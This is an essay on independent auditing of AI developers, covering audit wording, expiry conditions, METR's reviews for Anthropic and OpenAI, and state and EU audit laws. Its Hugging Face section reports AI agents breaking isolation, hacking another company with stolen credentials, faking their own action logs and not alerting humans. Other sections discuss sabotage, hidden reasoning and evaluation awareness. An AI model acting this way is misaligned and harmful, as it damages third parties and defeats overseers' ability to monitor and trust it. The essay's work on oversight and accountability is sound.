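> Between March 2 and March 20, we tested version 4.1, with its public filters on, using 3,000 requests chosen at random from February's computer security questions. We found no answer that would help an attacker. If later requests resemble these, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 should produce such an answer (95% confidence). We did not test persistent attackers, long tasks or internal versions. In 40% of the tests, the model's reasoning included a statement that it might be in a test.

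The version the test results support is longer and less reassuring, but a reader can tell what would prove it wrong. A bank that plans to use the model for long tasks can see that the audit doesn't cover them. This version no longer includes the word "safe" because the auditor examined only one kind of danger.

In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion, the auditor found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The example sensibly includes the length of the evaluation and the type of access, but this wording can still mislead, because it could also fit a model that helps with one attack in ten, or only with well-known attacks. The auditor should say what success rate counts as "reliably" and which attacks count as "novel", or drop both words.

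An auditor who reads 60 randomly chosen records and finds no breach can say that a breach rate above about 5% is unlikely, but not that the company follows its release policy.

Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections should go on record along with the auditor's response. A publicity department will want to cut the caveats first, so the auditor should insist that any public summary keep the main ones.

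### Expiry dates and events that void a conclusion

The March conclusion applies to version 4.1 with one set of filters, so configuration drift can make it out of date. Suppose a developer changes its system twice a month, and each change has a 5% chance of affecting the result. The chance that at least one change has affected the result is 46% after six months and 71% after a year. An annual audit of a fast-changing chatbot could be out of date for much of the year.

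Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. An auditor might review a company's governance and security once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor the public system continuously. Each conclusion should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically if any of them changes materially. Similarly, in aviation, an organization that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

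AI has no agreed definition of a material change. A reasonable contract would set an expiry date and also suspend the conclusion after any of these events:

- The developer trains the model further or replaces it.
- It gives the model a new tool or permission, or loosens a filter.
- It offers the system to a new group of users, or starts using it for a new kind of work.
- A serious incident occurs of a type that the audit said was unlikely.
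- Somebody publishes a method that gets past the safeguards or brings out an ability the auditor didn't find.
- The auditor learns that the test questions leaked, or that the company withheld or falsified evidence.

Serious incidents already make developers reconsider their own judgments. OpenAI, for example, paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after incidents occurred during that use, and rebuilt the safeguards. An outside auditor's conclusion about such a model shouldn't remain in force while the developer has stopped using it.

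Suspending a conclusion means only that nobody has checked the new version, not that the system has become dangerous. For a small change, the auditor could rerun the automated tests overnight and restore the conclusion if the results are the same. A new model or falsified evidence should void the conclusion and require a new audit. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to every update, which would be expensive and might discourage developers from fixing problems quickly.

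The Institute for Security and Technology concludes from Mythos Preview that testing before release should continue, but with more reliance on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and repeatedly renewing permission to operate them. This would help with both evaluation awareness and expiry, because each renewal could consider how the model had behaved in real use since the last one.

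The contract should define these events so that an outsider can check whether they have happened. An auditor can check "any change to the weights, tools or filter settings" against the company's logs. "Any significant change" would let the developer decide what is significant, much as employers in New York decided for themselves whether the hiring law applied to them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker of each company's auditor and latest conclusions. If it marked suspended conclusions, customers could see when a company was still advertising an audit that no longer applied.

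## How outside reviews of AI developers have been carried out so far

The best-documented outside reviews of AI developers come from one organization, METR. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage anything important. METR (2025) also examined how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company, Hugging Face.

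| | Anthropic's sabotage report | OpenAI's gpt-oss tests | OpenAI and Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Access | Unredacted report, internal evidence, written answers, one structured staff interview | Draft paper, description of the training data, test records from another model, a meeting with researchers | About 1,300 agents' records, over 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine researchers |
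| Time | About ten weeks | Undisclosed | Six days on site, four weeks in all |
| Payment | No fee (METR's standard policy) | No fee (METR's standard policy) | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use |
| Result | Agreement that the risk was very low, with three significant objections | 17 recommendations | An account of what about 1,200 agents did and why |
| Published | The review, unaltered by Anthropic | A summary, minus one passage | A long report with redactions |
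| What changed | Anthropic corrected and revised its report | OpenAI adopted nine recommendations | OpenAI says it now monitors its agents more closely |

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. They argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of taking harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Their argument relied on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no lasting dangerous goals.

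METR received a draft on August 20, 2025, and then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its judgment would depend on. Anthropic had to say, for example, whether it had trained the model in a way that would hide an ability, and whether METR had seen everything that researchers would consider essential. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers. This safeguard takes little effort, and it makes a false answer riskier for a company if hundreds of its staff could recognize it as false.

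One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be unreliable. The company first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, which makes its reasoning much less useful to an auditor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the clearest case so far of an outside reviewer correcting a fact that a safety argument depended on.

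Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its computing had scaled up between models, and the public still can't read the answers to the checklist.

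In its review of Opus 4, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disagreed with part of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't hide bad motives without planning the deception in writing. METR thought a model might learn not to mention such motives, much as it might learn to recognize tests without reasoning about them. Anthropic's behavior tests would then be weaker evidence than it claimed. METR still accepted the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable and earlier models hadn't caused such problems. The first reason gets weaker as models become more capable, so the review doesn't show that the risk from a much more capable model would be low.

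An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's documents. In March 2026 it published reviews of two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and promised another if Anthropic's final text changed in ways that affected METR's opinion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, calls the evidence generally clear but says more analysis would help in places. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. METR again published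 an original and an updated review, explained the differences, and recommended that readers use the original.

Publishing both versions is an improvement on 2025, when readers got the final review and only a count of the issues in an earlier draft. With both, readers can see what the company got wrong in its first attempt. If auditors publish only the final version, a developer that submits careless work and fixes whatever the auditor finds will look as good as one that got it right the first time.

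By December, METR also listed an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, and exercises in which it tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Because anyone can download the weights and train the model further, testing only the released version would have missed the main danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI simulated an attacker by retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders whether its method was good enough.

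METR's review was narrow in scope. OpenAI wanted recommendations only if they would improve the tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could get. METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The test records METR first saw came from o4-mini, an older model on which OpenAI had tried out the method. So METR was reviewing a plan for an experiment, which OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss.

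The review still led to better tests. OpenAI's previous model, o3, had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which asks about errors in laboratory procedures. A model that also beat the experts on ProtocolQA might have crossed OpenAI's danger threshold, so METR asked for extra checks on that test. An earlier version of ProtocolQA turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added more relevant material to the retraining, as METR had suggested.

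OpenAI listed in the model's documentation which outside recommendations it had and had not adopted. It counted nine of METR's 17 as adopted. METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one of the nine only partly addressed.

METR wanted clear criteria for deciding when a model had reached "High" capability, the level that triggers stronger precautions under OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had written down internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. According to OpenAI, its safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High". Without knowing what "High" means, an outside auditor could praise the tests but couldn't confirm that conclusion.

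A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. The comparison covered OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI hadn't fully met. Protecting drafts is a normal business practice, but here it also hid evidence about the main unresolved disagreement. METR deserves credit for disclosing the cut in a footnote.

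### Government testing before release

The British and American AI institutes have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and taxpayers pay for the work. In late 2024 they published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Both institutes had limited time to test the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried to break Sonnet's safeguards, and the American institute found that publicly known tricks routinely got past them.

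These tests were broader than the gpt-oss review, and government staff ran them themselves instead of commenting on the developer's tests. But they were evaluations rather than audits, because the reports described what the models could do under particular conditions and did not judge whether either model was safe to release.

It's also difficult to establish what these tests changed. Developers fixed problems that the institutes found, but to measure the effect, an outsider would need a list of every problem the institutes reported and what the developer did about each one. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss is closer to such a list than the joint reports are.

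### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They used stolen credentials and downloaded private datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

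The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had just called for companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed that METR would answer seven questions about what the agents did and why. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, conducted the review.

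OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover, and the agreement left out several questions METR had proposed, such as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. It also left out the extent of the security breach, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR's mandate was therefore to investigate the agents' behavior, not to judge OpenAI's.

#### Checking whether the evidence was complete

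The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first provided records of about 80 agents that its staff had selected, and later about 200 more. METR didn't assume that these were representative. During its second visit, it drew a random sample of messages between agents and looked for the senders in the records it had. Fifteen messages in the sample concerned the attack, and METR had records for the senders of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that METR had seen about 30% of the relevant activity.

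OpenAI then invited METR back a third time and gave it about 1,200 agents' records, chosen by a simple search that METR could understand and check. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR could identify the agent behind 99. When a company supplies the evidence for an audit, it is good to test that evidence this way, against a second source that the company didn't select from.

The extra records changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had successfully faked entries in the records of their own actions. It found such entries in about 7% of the records. All the faked entries it found were small experiments, but an auditor who relied on the records would want to know that the agents had learned to alter them. METR also concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how their test was graded, whereas earlier reports said they had been trying to steal the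 answers. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. METR found between three and six that briefly considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

If OpenAI had limited METR to the original two days, METR would have published a less accurate account with many caveats. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR back, but the agreement does not appear to have required it to.

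#### Analyzing the evidence with a suspect

There were over a thousand records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and three people couldn't read them all in six days, so METR used AI agents to do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI gave METR free credits to use the model. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, roughly the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. The credits were not a fee, and METR couldn't spend them on anything else. But METR couldn't have done the investigation without them, so OpenAI controlled how much analysis was possible. OpenAI also limited how fast METR could use the model, and had raised that limit tenfold by the final visit.

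METR acknowledges the risks of using GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis. Its AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out and wasn't confident it would have noticed.

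Using a rival company's model to analyze the records would have made the analysis more independent, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential records to a competitor. A better option might be for auditors to run an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers. At a minimum, auditors could have a second, unrelated model reread a random sample of the records and check how often the two models disagreed. People could then concentrate on the records where they did.

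#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

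METR also disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected its decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive claims. This unusually honest admission is direct evidence of the conflict of interest that arises when an unpaid evaluator depends on developers for access.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. The criticism seems a little harsh, since OpenAI provided far more data than it had originally planned to. But the comparison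 is good, because an airline can't choose which questions crash investigators ask.

Amodei's September proposal for assessors inside AI companies would give developers somewhat less control over publication. Krywko reports that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Chiodo objected that a company that starts by reserving a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since some details of an attack would help other attackers. A more practical concern is that neither the terms of the Hugging Face investigation nor Amodei's proposal, as Krywko describes it, lets an outsider settle disputes about whether something is proprietary.

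#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says METR and Redwood's work informed OpenAI's own analysis. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings and suggest improvements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI says it now pays much more attention to its agents' written reasoning and monitors their tool use more closely. METR didn't assess these changes or see OpenAI's report before publication, so its investigation isn't an endorsement of the changes or the report.

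### The dismissals at OpenAI

About five weeks after METR published, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

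The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press or doing anything wrong in their contact with METR. They worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

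The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations and the researchers' accounts of private conversations are hard to check. An employee can break confidentiality rules while talking to an authorized investigator, for instance by sharing files the agreement doesn't cover, but a company can also use vague rules to punish someone for being too helpful.

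The dispute could harm later reviews by making researchers say as little as possible to auditors, even if OpenAI had good reasons for every dismissal. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. METR relied on nine OpenAI researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data. Future audit agreements should therefore state in writing what staff may share, who can approve exceptions, and that honest cooperation within those limits is not misconduct. They could also require the company to tell the auditor if it disciplines anyone who took part. These rules would protect the company too, because it could point to the specific term an employee had broken.

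### What voluntary reviews can and cannot show

These cases show that outsiders can do useful work on confidential material. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Opus 4, its advice improved OpenAI's biology tests, and its sampling showed how incomplete the first Hugging Face records were. In each case METR also published disagreements or limitations that the developer might have preferred to leave out. Anthropic has repeatedly agreed to outside review, which weakens developers' claims that it is impractical.

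The cases can't show how often developers' safety claims are wrong, because developers decided which claims to submit. Suppose developers write twenty risk reports and five contain serious errors. If the companies request reviews of only the ten reports they feel surest about, and those are all sound, the reviewers will find no serious errors, even though a quarter of the twenty reports contain them. There is also no public record of how many developers considered a review and decided against it, so the share that refused is unknown.

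The developers' control over scope creates a similar problem. METR didn't reject a developer's overall conclusion about safety in any of the three cases in the table, but OpenAI hadn't asked it to assess such a conclusion for gpt-oss or the Hugging Face incident. METR gave an overall verdict only on Opus 4 and 4.1, and it accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because the models were too weak to do much damage. These cases therefore don't show what a developer does when an outsider tells it that a model is too dangerous to release.

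Incidents are harder to keep private when they have an outside victim. Hugging Face knew about the attack and published its own timeline, so OpenAI would have faced questions with or without METR. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the public might never have heard about it, and OpenAI would have had less reason to let anyone investigate. The commenter on LessWrong suggested requiring an investigation whenever an incident passes a severity threshold set in advance. That would cover incidents a company would rather investigate alone, provided the law also required the company to report them.

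## Writing an audit requirement into law

When outside review is voluntary, developers choose which of their claims outsiders examine. A law can remove that choice, but its drafters must decide which companies need an audit, how often, what the auditor must determine, who reads the report and what happens after a bad report. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

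### Which measures are law

Illinois was the first American state to require regular independent audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July.

Law firms' summaries of Illinois SB 315 disagree about its dates. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the signing on July 6 and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) on July 7, a minor difference. Under the statute, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only the duties to keep a safety framework and to have an audit begin later, in 2028. But Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the effective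 date. A large developer that relied on Cooley's date could file its first disclosure statement a year late, with a penalty of $1,000 a day.

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), AI auditors that it considers competent and independent. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to be audited. Virginia's HB 797 also addresses independent verification.

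On December 7, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the Assure Act, which would go much further by putting state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. The legislature hasn't voted on it yet.

In Europe, the Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to have a yearly audit, though it isn't specifically about AI. The EU's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice rely on outside evaluation of models instead.

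| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must accept outside review | How often | Who picks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developers above a computing and a revenue threshold | Yearly | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | No set interval | The developer |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with the register due by 2029 | Nobody | No set interval | The developer, from registered auditors |
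| California AB 1 | Introduced | Developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research | Ongoing | The state |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Signatories with the most capable models | For each model, with exceptions | The developer |
| EU Digital Services Act | Law | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yearly | The platform |

### Who is covered

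The Illinois law requires an audit of any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

The computing test counts later training as well as the original training run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it. Neither amount exceeds the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ does. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

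The revenue test is easier to criticize. A startup that spent $2 billion on a very capable model and earned $100 million from it wouldn't need an audit. Nor would a company that kept its best model for internal research and sold nothing, unless it belonged to a larger group. The Assure Act would cover both companies because it would apply its strictest rules to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Spending is also a better guide to how dangerous a developer's models might be, since revenue depends mostly on how well they sell.

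*RTFB*, a commentary on the Assure Act, notes that the bill would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations (Mowshowitz, 2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the same threshold poses *systemic risk*. Any fixed threshold will become less accurate over time, because better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. A legislature could let an agency revise the number, though companies would lobby the agency too.

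These thresholds still avoid the worst mistake in New York City's hiring law, which let employers exempt themselves by deciding how much weight they gave a piece of software. Anyone can look up a listed company's revenue. Illinois will also publish a list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which outsiders can compare with the audits that appear. A company could still hide a large training run, but it couldn't easily claim to have misunderstood the rule.

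The Illinois law is narrower in the risks it covers. A *catastrophic risk* has to involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
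- escaped the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition excludes emotional dependence on chatbots and fraud that people commit with a chatbot's help, however many victims there are. An audit under this law therefore covers only part of the four risk categories that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### How often

In Illinois, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer could release a model in February 2028, hire its auditor in December and receive the report in the spring of 2029, when it might already have replaced the model several times.

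The law also doesn't require a new audit when a developer changes its system. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a report that includes summaries of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These reports are more timely than the audits, but the developer writes them itself.

Vietnam's AI law, as Cooley describes it, requires assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before release and again after significant changes. Auditing after significant changes suits AI better than auditing at fixed intervals, provided that the law defines a significant change by something outsiders can check. A yearly audit is still useful for a company's governance and security, which change more slowly. The best law would probably require both kinds of audit and set a deadline for each report.

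### What the auditor must conclude

An Illinois auditor mainly determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

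The Act doesn't define substantial compliance. Suppose a framework requires five safety tests before every release, and the developer runs all five for eleven releases but only four for the twelfth. One auditor might call this substantial compliance because the developer ran 59 of the 60 tests. Another might disagree because the missing test concerned biological weapons and the twelfth model was the most capable. The second auditor's approach is better, since a count of tests doesn't show how much each one matters.

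The auditor must report more than a pass or fail. The report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements where appropriate. It must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the rules. The auditor must describe the methods used, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

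The law is vague about how much work should support the auditor's conclusion. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't specify whether they should provide limited or reasonable assurance. Two auditors could therefore both report substantial compliance after very different amounts of checking. A legislature could easily fix this by setting a minimum level of assurance.

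The Act could also leave auditors with too little access. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't expressly give auditors a right to interview staff or test models. A developer could argue that "materials" means only documents. If that argument succeeded, the auditor would have trouble finding out whether staff follow the framework.

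The statute limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, although Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15, and whistleblower protection is in Section 20. An auditor might still look at incidents, because the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to them. But nobody has to check whether the company reported every incident on time, which is among the things outsiders would most like to know.

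Section 10 also sets few standards for a framework's quality. It requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, so a developer could write a short, undemanding framework that covers all ten, follow it and pass the audit.

### Who may do the work

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have shown it is competent to do the audit and must have experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the next year, a weakness that Gujarat's old system also had.

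California's SB 813 focuses on the auditors. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO needs technical expertise and ways to manage conflicts of interest. It may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. Auditors don't have to seek designation, and developers don't have to hire an IVO.

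CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a page with the official summaries of the other law, shows that from January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules, presumably because their own board already regulates them.

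Auditors will have to register to do business, while designation as an IVO will be an optional mark of quality. A registration number is therefore not evidence of an auditor's skill.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company they had audited. The final version is weaker, banning them from seeking or negotiating for such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore start discussing a job with the company as soon as their work on the audit ends, unless the law's general ban on conflicting interests prevents it.

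The Assure Act goes furthest because the state would assign the evaluators. A developer couldn't pick a lenient one or dismiss one for being strict, and the evaluators would be inside the company when it made decisions. The state would still need to move them between companies to keep them independent. If the bill passes, it will be the first real test in frontier AI of the main lesson from Gujarat, that a company shouldn't choose its own auditor.

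### Who sees the report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, an Illinois developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets, anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, and anything the law requires it to keep private. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

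The two state offices can ask for the audit report, but the Act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to have some, but the audit provisions give officials no clear right to demand one. Cooley tells clients that they must give the report to the two offices and does not mention redaction.

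This looks like a mistake. Officials already receive confidential summaries of how developers assess the risks of their internal models, and the Act requires them to protect those summaries. They could protect an audit report in the same way. The developer now decides what counts as a trade secret, and no outsider checks that decision. Illinois could require the auditor to state publicly whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report.

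Employees who know what is behind a redaction have some protection. The Act lists who may receive safety staff's reports of a danger or a violation. The list includes state and federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not the outside auditor. A separate amendment to the state's Whistleblower Act bars retaliation against an employee who discloses a violation in good faith, and doesn't limit who may receive the disclosure. That probably covers telling an auditor about a violation, but perhaps not ordinary help, such as explaining confusing test records. Given the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, a law should protect employees who do either.

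### What follows a bad audit

An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation of the Illinois law. The developer doesn't have to fix what the auditor found, respond to the recommendations or delay a release.

A developer can be penalized for what its audit report reveals. It violates the Act if it fails to follow its own framework, misleads the public about its compliance, publishes an inadequate document or has no audit at all. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

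These are small penalties for companies of this size. For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of that revenue, and for one with $10 billion it is 0.01%. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would also cost about $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might lose no more in fines than it saved in fees. Bad publicity and the larger penalties for later violations would probably deter most companies, but a legislature shouldn't depend on that.

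The penalty for breaking a framework also gives companies a further reason to promise little.

European law deals better with unfavorable audits. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform has one month to say how it will act on each of its auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. This requirement costs almost nothing and gives the next auditor something specific to check. Illinois could copy it without raising any fines. The European Commission can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law, or up to $600 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

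Some American proposals would let officials intervene directly. Under the Assure Act, California's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend the training, use or release of a model, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). An evaluator's warning could lead to action within days, whereas a lawsuit for violating a framework might take years. This power is easier to misuse, so the developer needs a quick way to appeal.

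Newsweek also describes SB 27, a second California bill introduced on the same day. The bill would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between reducing risk, research and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. The state could then limit the share that goes to frontier research. An error in the audit would have immediate consequences, because the limit would depend on accurate figures.

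### Outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. It doesn't require an outside audit. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, it requires a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. Providers can carry out most of these assessments themselves.

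The Code of Practice goes further. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own testing. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, because there are few evaluators and many minor updates. But the developer makes the first judgment about whether a model is similar enough to be exempt, and outside testing would be one of the best ways to check that. The EU's AI Office should look especially closely at models that developers have exempted for similarity.

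The results go to the AI Office as part of a report on each model. Developers have to publish only summaries, and only as far as these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models may prove more important than the Code, because it also applies to developers that refuse to sign, and the developer doesn't choose the experts.

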